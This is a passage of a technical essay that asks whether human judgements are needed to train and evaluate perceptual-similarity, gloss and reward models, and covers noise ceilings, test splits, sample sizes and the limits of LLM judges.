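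The human-trained network's matrix has a clear boundary between metals and non-metals, with large blocks for fully matte materials and for very shiny plastics. The BRDF-trained network's matrix has no such boundary. Matte materials form a small cluster, nearly everything else lies far apart, and very glossy plastics sit close to very glossy metals. One might expect this from a physical measure, since polished steel and polished plastic both have a sharp highlight in the same few directions. The classification network grouped only pictures of the same material and showed no sign of placing similar materials near one another.

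A triplet test misses much of this because it depends only on which of two distances is shorter. If the reference is polished steel and the candidates are shiny black plastic and felt, both networks should place the plastic closer to the steel. They are more likely to differ if the candidates are shiny plastic and a dull, rough metal, because training on human judgments would tend to favor the metal and training on BRDFs the plastic. Agreement on the whole test depends on how often gloss and metal conflict in this way.

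A study of the human-trained network suggests that they are uncommon. For his bachelor's thesis, *Percepción de materiales*, Galve Ceamanos (2020), one of Delanoy's co-authors, fed the network pictures of the 100 MERL materials and 306 blends of them. He then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the resulting vectors varied most. One direction, running from matte to glossy materials, accounted for about 93% of the variance, although he had expected a complicated space. The next direction, which followed colour, accounted for about 3%.

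Average squared distance is proportional to total variance, so the gloss direction accounts for about 93% of the average squared distance between two images in this space. Galve Ceamanos could also separate metallic from non-metallic materials, but that boundary cut across the same direction as the one between glossy and dull materials. Most metals in the collection are shiny, and the two properties usually coincide.

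This could explain the near tie. If people's answers to this question about these materials depended mostly on gloss, any signal that orders materials by gloss would predict most of the answers, and the cube-root formula apparently orders them that way. Human labels would then have taught the network something more about metals that seldom affects its test score. This explanation could be wrong, because the variance describes the network's space, and people may use distinctions that the network never learned. One could check it by computing agreement separately for triplets in which gloss and metal conflict. Lagunas and colleagues broke down their results by type of material, but Delanoy and colleagues give only one figure for each network.

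### Is it the structure of the network?

Delanoy and colleagues attribute the result to the network itself. In the abstract, they suggest that its structure leads to a representation in line with human perception, provided that the training metric represents human judgement well enough. On the poster, they claim that this happens "even when trained with a metric that does not align very well with it". This is in tension with the condition in the abstract, because they now treat the formula as a poor metric and give most of the credit to the network.

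Their classification network is evidence against the stronger claim that the structure of a deep network is enough to produce human-like similarity. It shared the general design of the other two networks but agreed with people only 59% of the time, less often than the formula did. The version that Lagunas and colleagues trained without human answers did no better.

Networks trained on the same human answers can perform differently depending on their architecture. When Lagunas and colleagues trained VGG on these answers, it reached 76.4%, but DenseNet, another well-known image network, reached only 63.5%. That is lower than the cube-root formula, which had no training. They attribute DenseNet's result to its small number of parameters, which they think made it hard to train. A deep architecture can therefore perform poorly even with human labels.

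The remaining claim is narrower but, I think, more interesting for reward models. A suitable network that learns degrees of similarity from a mediocre formula can agree with people almost as often as one that learns them from people. The formula had to carry some relevant information, and the network had to be able to improve on it. The network's "structure" includes the arrangement of its layers, its ImageNet weights and its use of pictures as input, and the experiment does not show which of these produced the improvement.

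Testing two more networks would separate these causes. The first is the ResNet with its ImageNet weights unchanged. If it agreed with people 78% of the time, neither the formula nor the human answers would have added much, and the classification network would have scored badly because its training damaged good features. If it agreed 60% of the time, nearly all of the gain would have come from learning degrees of similarity. Other results leave both outcomes open, since unchanged features did almost as well as trained ones on damaged photographs but much worse on the odd-one-out task. The second is a ResNet trained on the formula from random weights, which would show how much of the improvement over the formula comes from ImageNet.

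### How firm is the gap?

The two-point difference is small for this test, and the abstract gives no error bars. Both figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the unrounded gap could be between one and three points. Ye counts 2,738 test triplets without a tied vote. If Delanoy and colleagues used about as many, the 95% margin on a score of 80% would be about 1.5 points either way, and wider after accounting for the repeated use of the same 100 materials.

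Results differ between reports by about as much as they differ between training on people and training on the formula. For the human-trained network, agreement on colour images was 80.7% in the original paper, 82% in the abstract and 82.0% in Ye's replication. On grey images, the original paper and the abstract differ by more than two points, which is more than the abstract's gap between the two kinds of training. The choice of loss mattered more than either the report or the kind of training. When Lagunas and colleagues trained on the human answers, agreement was 74.1% with the triplet loss alone and 82.3% with the probability-based term alone. They kept the combination because it reproduced the distances between materials better, although it picked the majority's choice slightly less often.

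These figures are compatible with human answers giving no advantage, or an advantage of three or four points. Delanoy and colleagues report a single result for each network, and repeated training runs with different random seeds would narrow the range.

The abstract also doesn't say how the triplets for the BRDF-trained network were chosen, which affects how to interpret the near tie. A formula can label all 495,000 possible comparisons with very little computation, 19 times as many as people answered. If the BRDF-trained network learned from all of them, it had far more data than the human-trained network but performed about the same, so each human answer may have been many times as useful for training as a formula label. If it learned from the same 26,000 triplets as the human-trained network, the amounts of data were equal, but human answers still influenced its training, because the adaptive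 procedure had used them to decide which triplets to ask about.

A third possibility is that the researchers kept only triplets with a large difference between the two distances. Labels from clear cases are usually more reliable. In Ye's replication, the human-trained network agreed with 93.3% of the choices on which all five voters agreed and with 61.3% of those that split three to two. If the formula also matches people's choices more often in clear cases, a network trained only on those cases would have had better labels than the 67% suggests, and its success would be less surprising.

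The test also covers a narrow range of materials. Ye tried the human-trained network on renderings from a later collection, all under lighting not used in training. The network chose the expected candidate 66.9% of the time on familiar shapes and materials, but only 54.3% of the time on new shapes and materials, barely above chance. No one had judged these triplets directly. Ye derived the expected answers from people's ratings of properties such as gloss and metallic look, and from each material's base colour, so that rule may explain part of the shortfall.

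If the human-trained network does generalise this poorly, the formula has a practical advantage. A developer would have to recruit annotators again to label 100 new materials, while the formula requires only the materials' BRDFs. That advantage disappears with ordinary photographs, which come without a measured BRDF. The near tie also may not hold for new materials, since Delanoy and colleagues established it only for the original 100.

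## Perceived gloss: unsupervised features, automatic labels and a few human ratings

In the material study, a physical formula was almost as good a training signal as people's answers, but the main set of pictures showed one object in one light, so all differences in appearance came from the material. Gloss, or how shiny a surface looks, is a harder test when shape and lighting vary. A surface with deep bumps usually looks shinier than a nearly flat one of the same material, and a shiny object can look matte in diffuse light. A physical measure of the material doesn't change with shape or lighting, so a model that predicts people's judgements also has to reproduce their errors.

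Those errors are regular. For *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (2026), Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues rendered 36 shapes in 36 lighting environments from three viewpoints each, making 3,888 images. They analysed the answers of 295 people, who moved a slider until a reference object looked as glossy as the one in the picture. One person's settings typically correlated 0.46 with the true reflectance but 0.86 with the average settings of others who saw the same images. Among the large errors, shiny objects looked dull much more often than dull objects looked shiny.

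### A network trained only on pictures

In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) tested whether a network could acquire these errors without any human ratings. They rendered 10,000 pictures of a bumpy sheet seen from above. About half the surfaces had high specular (mirror-like) reflectance, and the rest had low. Colour, depth of relief and lighting varied independently of specular reflectance.

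They trained ten copies of each of two networks. The first, a PixelVAE, received no labels. One part compresses a picture into ten numbers, and the other predicts each pixel from those numbers and the pixels before it. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the actual pixels. Ten numbers cannot store a whole picture, so they help most when they capture something that affects all of it, such as the lighting. The second network, a ResNet, learned to classify surfaces as high or low gloss from labels based on their true reflectance, and got 99.4% right. It also had a layer of ten numbers.

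Neither set of ten numbers is a gloss score. To obtain one, Storrs and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to 7,500 pictures labelled with their true reflectance class. The classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two classes, and a picture's score is its distance from that boundary:

gloss(z) = (w · z + b) / ‖w‖

where z is the list of ten numbers, and w and b are the fitted weights and offset. A positive score means glossy. "Unsupervised" therefore describes only the features, since an objective proxy signal still determined which direction in them counted as glossier. No human rating entered either model.

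Twenty people then rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces. The PixelVAE scores explained 84% of the variation in their ratings, more than the true reflectance values (73%) or the ResNet scores (40%).

The next test used 20 sequences of seven pictures in which only the depth of the bumps changed. True reflectance predicts no difference in gloss within a sequence, but people usually saw deeper bumps as glossier, and in seven sequences they saw the most gloss at a middle depth. Storrs and colleagues measured each model's fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. The median R² was 0.71 for the PixelVAE and −1.45 for the ResNet, which got the pattern backwards on almost every sequence.

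That contrast exaggerates the usual difference between the two models. Storrs and colleagues picked the sequences from 400 candidates because the models disagreed on them, and for half of them they also looked for failures of constancy by eye. This selection is useful for deciding between the models but not for estimating their average performance. On 40 pairs of pictures chosen to cover a wide range of PixelVAE predictions, the PixelVAE correlated with human judgments at 0.70, compared with 0.64 for features from a network trained to name ordinary objects.

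Both models used the same physical labels, which shaped every weight in the ResNet but only the eleven numbers of the readout in the PixelVAE model. A network trained to separate high from low reflectance can discard information about lighting and relief, which influence people's judgements. Storrs and colleagues could recover both more accurately from the PixelVAE than from the ResNet. A proxy signal may therefore do less harm when it only selects a direction in existing features. The crude two-class labels were only part of the problem, because a ResNet trained on continuous reflectance values matched people better than the original ResNet but less well than the PixelVAE.

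The two networks also differed in architecture. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed that difference by training one architecture on a weighted mixture of two goals, predicting an image's label and giving high probability to the training images. Agreement with people on the gloss test of Storrs and colleagues was highest at an intermediate mixture. The training goal therefore matters even with the same architecture, and image labels can add something to learning from images alone, but finding the best mixture required human judgements.

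The PixelVAE's predicted gloss also did not measurably change when Storrs and colleagues slid the highlights sideways, so that they no longer lined up with the bumps. People need that alignment to see bright patches as reflections. Networks that Morimoto and colleagues trained on human settings predicted less gloss, on average, when the highlights moved. The human labels may explain this difference, but those networks were also trained on a much wider range of shapes.

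### More shapes and more kinds of light

Unsupervised features are harder to use on complex scenes. *Towards latent representations of gloss in complex stimuli using unsupervised learning* (Guerrero-Viu, Serrano and colleagues, 2023) used real-world shapes and lighting with more than 300 measured materials. The features grouped the images mainly by shape and then by lighting. When shape and lighting were fixed, the order of the images matched perceived gloss reasonably well, but this is a weaker result than finding one gloss scale for every scene.

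Networks trained on physical labels also predicted human gloss settings poorly on varied scenes. Morimoto and colleagues trained some networks on human settings and others on true reflectance. With several hundred thousand extra images, a ResNet trained on reflectance reached a correlation of about 0.9 with true reflectance but stayed below 0.5 with human settings. Predicting reflectance perfectly would not have helped much, because reflectance itself correlated only 0.52 with the average human setting. A far simpler network, with a single filter of 15 by 15 pixels, was trained on human settings for 3,564 images. Its correlation with human settings reached 0.65 on images with shapes or lighting that were absent from its training set.

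This is the opposite of the result for material similarity, where the network trained on the BRDF formula matched people's judgments better than the formula itself did. For gloss, a large network with enough pictures learned to correct for the shapes and lighting that mislead people, so it stopped making the human errors it needed to reproduce.

How well reflectance predicts perceived gloss also depends on the images tested. Reflectance explained 73% of the variation in ratings of the bumpy sheets, but only 27% of the variation in average gloss settings across the 36 shapes and 36 lighting environments. Morimoto and colleagues found that the link could look much stronger when they analysed only a few shapes or lights. They did not train an unsupervised network on their images, so it is unknown whether the PixelVAE's advantage would hold for those images.

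General-purpose models come closer to people on a related task. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and 12 vision-language models a reference object and asked which of two candidates had the same material. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 80.2% for people. Its pattern of errors was different, however. It was slightly better than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) but clearly worse when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%).

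### Three automatic labels

Guerrero-Viu, Subias and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Perceived Gloss*, combined human ratings with weak labels, which are rough labels that a program can compute. They started with 23,616 rendered images from a 2021 dataset, which people had rated for gloss from 1 to 7. That dataset had required more than 200,000 ratings from over 3,000 people. The team then rendered 38,250 new images that nobody rated, and computed three alternative weak labels for each on the same scale.

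The first label uses two settings in the rendering software, the specular strength s and the roughness r:

label = 0.95s + 4(0.5 − 1.2r²), rounded to a whole number

For a surface with s = 2.5 and r = 0.1, the formula gives 4.33, so the label is 4. Raising the roughness r to 0.5 lowers the result to 3.18 and the label to 3. The researchers chose the weights by trial and error to balance the distribution of labels.

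The second label is the skewness of the brightness values in the picture:

skewness = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)³ / σ³

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, x̄ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of pixels on the object. A few bright highlights on a dark surface produce high skewness. For example, if nine pixels have brightness 1 and one has brightness 11, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 3 and the skewness is 2.67. Skewness is zero if the brightness values are symmetric around the mean.

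The third label adapts an industrial gloss test, which compares a sample with polished black glass. The program calculates the light R from each surface at 20 degrees from the perpendicular and takes

label = log(R_surface + 1) / log(R_glass + 1)

which it then expresses on the seven-point scale.

None of these labels changes with the lighting. The first and third depend only on the material. The second can vary with shape, but Guerrero-Viu and colleagues computed it under soft lighting and reused that value for pictures of the same object and material in any other light. The labels therefore contain none of the errors that people make when the light changes, so a model has to get those errors from human ratings or from its pretrained features.

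Guerrero-Viu and colleagues pooled the human and automatic labels. They took VGG with its ImageNet weights, added layers that reduce each picture to 20 numbers, and trained a linear readout to turn those numbers into a gloss score. The loss was the average absolute difference between score and label, with both kinds of label weighted equally. Giving the human ratings five times the weight made predictions worse, perhaps because the network then learned too little from the more varied new images.

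### Replacing labels and reducing their number

For the test, five people with experience in computer graphics rated another 310 images under controlled viewing conditions. The table shows the average absolute error against their median rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.1 equals 0.6 points on the seven-point scale.

| Human-rated images in training | No automatic labels | Material settings | Skewness | Black-glass ratio |
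|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23,616 | 0.151 | 0.121 | 0.139 | 0.148 |
| 20% of them | 0.209 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.180 |
| None | | 0.311 | 0.302 | 0.347 |

These results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse, that automatic labels can replace human ratings and that they can reduce the number needed. The first is true if training on automatic labels alone gives an error no higher than training on the full set of human ratings alone. The second is true if training on automatic labels and far fewer human ratings meets that same standard.

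The study supports using fewer human ratings. Training on a fifth of them, about 4,700 images, together with labels based on material settings gave an error of 0.154, nearly the same as the 0.151 from all the ratings alone. Guerrero-Viu and colleagues report this as a reduction of up to 80%. Labels based on skewness did almost as well, but those based on the black-glass ratio did not. A fifth of the ratings was again enough when they repeated the experiment with the material-settings labels and held the total at 23,616 images, so the reduction was not merely due to training on more images.

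The saving is relative to a network trained without automatic labels. With automatic labels, discarding 80% of the human ratings raises the error from 0.121 to 0.154, or by 27%. The first fifth of the ratings cuts the error from 0.311 to 0.154, and the rest still improve accuracy, but much less per image.

Automatic labels clearly failed to replace human ratings on this test. If the ratings of the 310 images were spread evenly over the seven levels, a model that always answered 4 would have an error of 0.286. All three networks trained only on automatic labels had larger errors. The comparison is approximate because Guerrero-Viu and colleagues describe the ratings as well balanced but do not give the exact distribution in the paper.

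Some of the failure may have come from the images or from the scale of the network's scores. The automatically labelled images all showed synthetic materials, while the human-rated ones showed measured materials, as did most of the test images. Adding human ratings therefore also added images that were more like the test set. Training on those same images with skewness labels would separate the two effects, but Guerrero-Viu and colleagues do not report this test. A network could also rank surfaces correctly and still have a large error because its scores were all too low. A few ratings might correct that.

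The measure of success also helps to explain why Storrs and colleagues got a better result without human ratings. They rescaled the model's scores and each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes most differences of scale. Their PixelVAE is evidence that physical labels can replace human ones for a simple set of surfaces. But they did not train a network on human ratings, so in the notation above they measured e(0, a) but not e(H, 0). Such a network might have matched people even more closely.

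Training on human ratings did not guarantee a good result either. The gloss predictor published with the 2021 dataset was trained on human ratings, but its error on the 310 images was 0.329. The error of Guerrero-Viu and colleagues' best network rose to 0.311 when they trained it without random flips, crops, rotations and similar changes to the images, as much as it rose when they left out every human rating.

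Human ratings seem to matter most where the automatic labels are least informative. When Guerrero-Viu and colleagues used only a fifth of the ratings, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's judgments fell by 0.07 on images that varied in bumpiness or lighting, but by 0.04 on images that varied in specular strength. The absolute error rose by similar amounts in all cases, so this is only weak evidence.

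### Photographs

Guerrero-Viu and colleagues also tested on an older set of 78 renderings and 20 photographs. With the labels based on material settings, the error was 0.224 using all the human ratings and 0.239 using a fifth of them, compared with 0.333 for the 2021 predictor. The paper gives no separate figure for the photographs, and it does not include a network of the same design trained only on human ratings. The results therefore show that cutting the ratings raised the error only slightly, but they cannot confirm the 80% saving.

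The network trained on all the ratings predicted a gloss of 2.5 out of 7 for a piece of knitted cloth, while the network trained on a fifth of them predicted 4.3, probably because it confused the contrast in the knitting with highlights. Even the better network sometimes rated multicoloured patterns and sharp shadows as glossy, and it failed to recognise flat mirrors.

Morimoto and colleagues used a larger set of 185 photographs that eight people had unanimously sorted into matte and glossy. Their single-filter network classified 91.9% correctly, compared with 71.9% for a three-layer network trained on the same human settings, although the three-layer network had done better on renderings. The researchers chose each network's cut-off between matte and glossy using these same photographs, so both figures are somewhat optimistic. The larger network had probably fitted the peculiarities of its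 rendered training images, despite being trained on human labels.

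## What agreement with held-out judgements measures

The two agreement scores in the material experiment are close, at 82% and 80%. What this implies about human labels depends on how the score treats split votes and how closely the test judgements resemble the answers used in training.

### Individual answers and majorities

Lagunas and colleagues report both raw and majority agreement. Raw agreement counts every person's answer separately, as the scores on damaged photographs do, while majority agreement counts each triplet once, using its more popular answer. A model that matches four out of five people's answers to a triplet gets 80% raw agreement on it but 100% majority agreement.

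To calculate the noise ceiling for raw agreement, Lagunas and colleagues used an oracle, a program that is given all the answers and always returns the majority's choice. The oracle scored 83.79%, so the winning candidate had about 84% of the votes on average.

Comparing a model's two scores gives a rough idea of where it makes mistakes. Suppose it picks the majority's choice on a share M of the triplets, and its errors fall at random. With a ceiling of C, its raw agreement would be

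raw = M × C + (1 − M) × (1 − C)

The second term is needed because a model that disagrees with the majority still agrees with the minority. For the human-trained network, M is 0.8069 and C is 0.8379, so the formula predicts raw agreement of 70.7%. The measured figure was 73.97%, which means the network's errors are concentrated on triplets where people disagreed more. From these figures, the majority's share of the votes works out to about 75% on the triplets the network got wrong and 86% on those it got right. In Ye's replication, the network did far better on unanimous triplets than on close ones, which supports this.

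An error on a 3–2 split still agrees with two of the five people, while an error on a unanimous triplet agrees with no one. If all the network's errors had been on unanimous triplets, its majority agreement would have been the same, but its raw agreement would have been only about 64%. Delanoy and colleagues give one figure per network, so the two-point gap between their networks could come from errors on close votes or from errors on triplets where people clearly agreed. If the BRDF-trained network's errors fell at random while the human-trained network's were still concentrated on split votes, the gap in raw agreement would be about four points.

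### How high the ceiling is

An oracle that sees the votes before it answers gets some of its agreement by chance. If five people vote by tossing coins, the larger side still has 68.75% of the votes on average, so a ceiling calculated from five votes can be close to 70% even when people have no shared preference.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, reports a ceiling of 74.1% with five raters, only about five points above the figure that random votes would give. It describes the ceiling as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but its formula divides the size of the majority by five, which counts the rater's own vote. On a 3–2 split, the formula gives 60%. If each rater's own vote is excluded, the three raters in the majority each face a 2–2 tie, and the other two each face a 3–1 vote against them. The figure is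 then 30% if a coin toss settles the ties.

It is safer to calculate the ceiling from one group of people and test against another. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this by splitting each item's annotators in two. The paper treats a classifier score that is still clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test answers have leaked into training, or that the two measurements don't match. It rules out superhuman performance as an explanation. *TASTE* similarly treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as suspect.

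The choice of method can change the ceiling a great deal. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen people compared each pair of clips from commercial speech generators. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of listeners agreed with it. When the researchers split each pair's listeners into random halves, the two halves favoured the same clip only 53% of the time. On an older collection with more audible faults, the figures were 88.7% and 81%. A score of 70% on the commercial clips would seem modest if the ceiling were 76.4%, but implausibly high if it were 53%.

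The oracle scores 100% on majority agreement because it has the votes that define the right answer. When Lagunas and colleagues repeated their comparisons with other shapes and lighting, the new majority matched the old one 84.59% of the time. Suppose a small group's majority matches the wider population's preference with probability q. Two such majorities then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.846 when q is about 0.92. By this estimate, even a perfect model of the population would score about 92%. The true figure could be higher, because the change of shape and lighting probably caused some of the disagreement, or lower, because triplets differ in difficulty.

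*TripScore* (2025), which builds a reward for travel plans, uses a three-option version of this calculation. Two people gave the same answer 71.7% of the time, which implies that one person matches the underlying truth 83.9% of the time. The model matched people 60.3% of the time, and the correction raises this to 68.9%, or 82% of the human figure. The formula assumes that people and the model make their errors independently. That assumption fails in the material data, where the network was wrong more often when people disagreed, so a correction of this kind would make a model look better than it is.

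The highest correlation a model can reach depends on the number of ratings per item too. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that no model could correlate above 0.74 with its ratings of street images, which had an average of 7.4 ratings each. With a single rating per image, the same formula gives a limit of 0.37.

The human-trained material network predicted the majority answer better than individual people did, at 80.69% to 77.53%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks, and so does training a network on many people's answers. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference matters. Its automatic judge graded 168 images that four people had also graded, and agreement was measured by κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.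 The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person but 0.73 against their majority, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. Comparing 0.73 with 0.53 would make the judge look far better than a person, although it agreed with each individual only about as well as they agreed with one another.

### Five things a test can hold out

"Held-out" can mean several things, and each rules out a different way for a model to score well without learning anything general.

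| New in the test | What the model can no longer rely on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | memory of particular pictures | Lagunas and colleagues' materials on a new shape |
| Triplets | memory of particular answers | the test file in their released data |
| Items | facts about particular materials or objects | Muttenthaler and colleagues' readout, tested on objects absent from its training |
| Judges | the tastes of particular people | Guerrero-Viu and colleagues' gloss test, with five new raters |
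| Tasks | one dataset's idea of the question | Fu and colleagues' metric, trained on whole images and tested on kinds of object |

As Lagunas and colleagues describe their test, it held out only images. They kept two views out of the training pictures but evaluated the network on the full set of about 26,000 triplets. Their breakdown by material covers 114,800 answers, nearly all of those they collected, and these answers had also trained the network. A network that had memorised people's choice of nickel over felt as a match for chrome would get credit for repeating it on a new picture.

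The released code, *material appearance similarity*, uses a stricter test, with training and test answers in separate files, and reports 81.99% agreement. The training file has 22,801 triplets and the test file has 3,000, according to cblearn, a Python library that distributes the data. Delanoy and colleagues report 82% for the human-trained network, which suggests that they used this split too, although their abstract doesn't describe one. The stricter test gave a slightly higher score than the original 80.69%, so memorised answers probably did not inflate the original result much, though the two figures may come from different training runs.

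However, both files cover the same 100 materials. A triplet compares two distances, one from the reference to each candidate, and 100 materials have 4,950 distances between them. The training triplets use 45,602 distances, counting repeats, so each one appears about nine times on average, though adaptive sampling makes the numbers uneven. A typical test triplet is therefore a new comparison between two distances that both appeared in the human answers used to train the network. The same pool of workers gave the training and test answers, looking at the same object in the same light.

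The BRDF-trained network had no such answers, only the formula's values for the same materials. This gave the human-trained network an advantage in the test that it might lose on new materials. It led by only two points even with that advantage, which I think makes the near tie more striking.

Data for a test on new materials may already exist. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.87 million triplet judgements on 600 photographs of 200 materials. Both networks take pictures as input, so a researcher could test them on these photographs without measuring any BRDFs. Both scores would probably fall, since the networks learned from renderings, but the size of the gap between them would still be informative.

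### How many judgements separate 82% from 80%

The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would vary if one repeated the test with a new sample of judgements. For the difference between 0.82 and 0.80, with n independent judgements for each model, it is

SE = √((0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n)

A common rule is to trust a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. For a two-point gap, the standard error can be at most 0.01, which requires about 3,100 triplets per model. The released test file has 3,000 triplets, some of them tied, so the gap falls just short of two standard errors.

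Both networks were probably tested on the same triplets. If so, fewer triplets are needed to detect a difference in accuracy, because those that both networks get right or both get wrong do not affect it. If exactly one network is right on 10% of the triplets, about 1,000 triplets are enough to detect a gap of two points. At 20%, it takes about 2,000. Delanoy and colleagues do not report how often the two networks disagreed.

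The shared materials have the opposite effect. A network that misplaces one material will get many triplets wrong for the same reason, so the errors are not independent. If m judgements concern the same reference material and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. Each material is the reference in about 30 of the 3,000 test triplets. The human-trained network's agreement ranged from 62% to 90% across categories of material, and that spread alone implies a ρ of about 0.03. Materials within a category must differ as well. If ρ is 0.05, 30 judgements are worth about 12 independent ones, and the whole test about 1,200.

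Adding triplets about the same materials would not solve this. With 100 materials and a ρ of 0.05, the test can never be equivalent to more than 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 independent judgements, fewer than the 3,100 required. Comparing the networks triplet by triplet would cancel the variation from difficulty they share, but not the variation from materials that only one of them misplaces. Delanoy and colleagues could estimate the real uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 100 materials at random with replacement and recalculating the gap each time, but reducing that uncertainty would require more materials.

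### Preference benchmarks

The same problems affect the data that developers use to train and test reward models for text. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each of more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the comparison if those differed by more than two points.

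Suppose five people answer 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The filter keeps the first three answers, which average 1.67, and drops the other two, which came from people who preferred the first reply. The dataset then records that the second reply is better. Wang and colleagues report a κ of 0.89 for the filtered data and attribute it partly to the filtering. That figure describes how consistent the remaining labels are, and it should not serve as an estimate of how often two people would agree about a new pair of replies.

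Agreement without this kind of filtering tends to be lower. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people independently checked 5% of the 1,331 pairs of legal answers and agreed about 80% of the time. That is only about 67 pairs, so the 95% margin of error is roughly ten points either way. A reward model that scored 78% on this benchmark might be at the ceiling or well below it.

Small samples also limit comparisons between reward models. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary and a public reward model on visitors' votes between chatbots, after removing ties. On 376 general prompts, the proprietary model predicted 74.2% of the votes and the public one 59.6%, a gap of more than four standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. On 200 miscellaneous prompts, the figures were 71.5% and 65.5%, a gap of only 1.3 standard errors. For video, *IsoVRBench* (2026) scored people and nine reward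 models on the same 45 pairs for each type of flaw. People beat the best reward model on every type, but on one type the scores were 84% and 80.5%, a difference within the sampling error for 45 pairs.

On some benchmarks, the best reward models agree with the labels more often than people usually agree with one another. By 2025, the best models had passed 95% on RewardBench, a popular reward model test. Wang and colleagues argue that RewardBench had stopped being useful, partly because models can guess the labels from irrelevant features. In its mathematics problems, for example, the correct solutions put the answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a model could pick the correct solution by its layout, without knowing any mathematics or what people prefer. GPT-4 supplied some of the other labels, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's choices.

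An average over easy and hard pairs can hide how well a model does on pairs where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a reward model's scores correlated 0.25 with human scores on 500 comparisons, but 0.17 on the 375 with the most annotator disagreement. For a small general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.28. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the average human score is less reliable when people disagree. How much is due to the models depends on the highest correlation any model could reach on the harder comparisons.

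### What a model judge can save

Thousands of test judgements are expensive, so developers often have a language model do the judging. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human judgements this can save. Let s be 1 if a person would count the evaluated model's answer as a success and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same answer. An average of many verdicts is cheap but may be biased. To correct it, an evaluator obtains human judgements for a small sample and computes

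estimate = average of s̃ on the large sample + average of (s − s̃) on the small sample

Suppose the judge passes 75% of the answers in the large sample. In the small sample, it passes 76%, while people pass 70%. The judge's pass rate is therefore six points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 69%.

The correction itself is uncertain, because it comes from a small number of human judgements, and more verdicts from the judge do not make it any more precise. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores and random sampling, no unbiased method can stretch the human judgements by more than a factor of

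1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between s and s̃. Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two.

The saving is usually smaller than that. If a model succeeds on 80% of prompts and a judge is right 80% of the time on both good and bad answers, ρ² is 0.26 and the factor is 1.36. A thousand human judgements plus unlimited verdicts from the judge would then be worth 1,360 human judgements.

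A judge can agree with most human judgements without reducing the number an evaluator needs. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random, the judge will agree with the human judgements on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. Its average pass rate will also match the model's success rate, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good. An evaluator who doesn't already know that the average is right would need as many human judgements as without the judge.

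Agreement is also a weak guarantee that a judge will rank models correctly. At 85% agreement, the judge's average can be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 too low for another, so without a correction only a difference above 30 points guarantees the right order. This is a worst case, but Dorner and colleagues found that real rankings can also be badly wrong. They graded the ten best models of July 2024 on the multiple-choice test MMLU against answers from Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, and the resulting order differed considerably from the true one.

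The theorem applies directly to reward models if s records whether the tested model picked the person's choice and a second reward model makes the choice in the person's place. If the second model is no more accurate than the tested one, using it could reduce the 3,100 judgements per model in the calculation above to about 1,550 at best. A developer who trains a reward model on an objective proxy signal may need no preference labels for training, but will still need many test judgements to find out how well the model works.

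In experiments on MMLU and on chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found factors below two in nearly every case. The clearest exception was a strong judge grading Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as that model, the limit rises from two to four, so model judges can save more on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

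Later methods use more information about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of false passes and false failures into the estimate and lets them vary between types of output. Another approach removes a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, but this works only if the preference is an error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Longer summaries tended to have higher human ratings (a correlation of 0.79), and correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best ones. The same correction helped on another test with human labels, where length was misleading. A developer would have needed human ratings to tell the two cases apart.

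## From agreement to necessity: the argument premise by premise

Researchers often treat a high agreement score as evidence for a further claim, that the model needed human labels to reach it. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. A model trained on human labels agrees with held-out judgements more often than earlier measures do.
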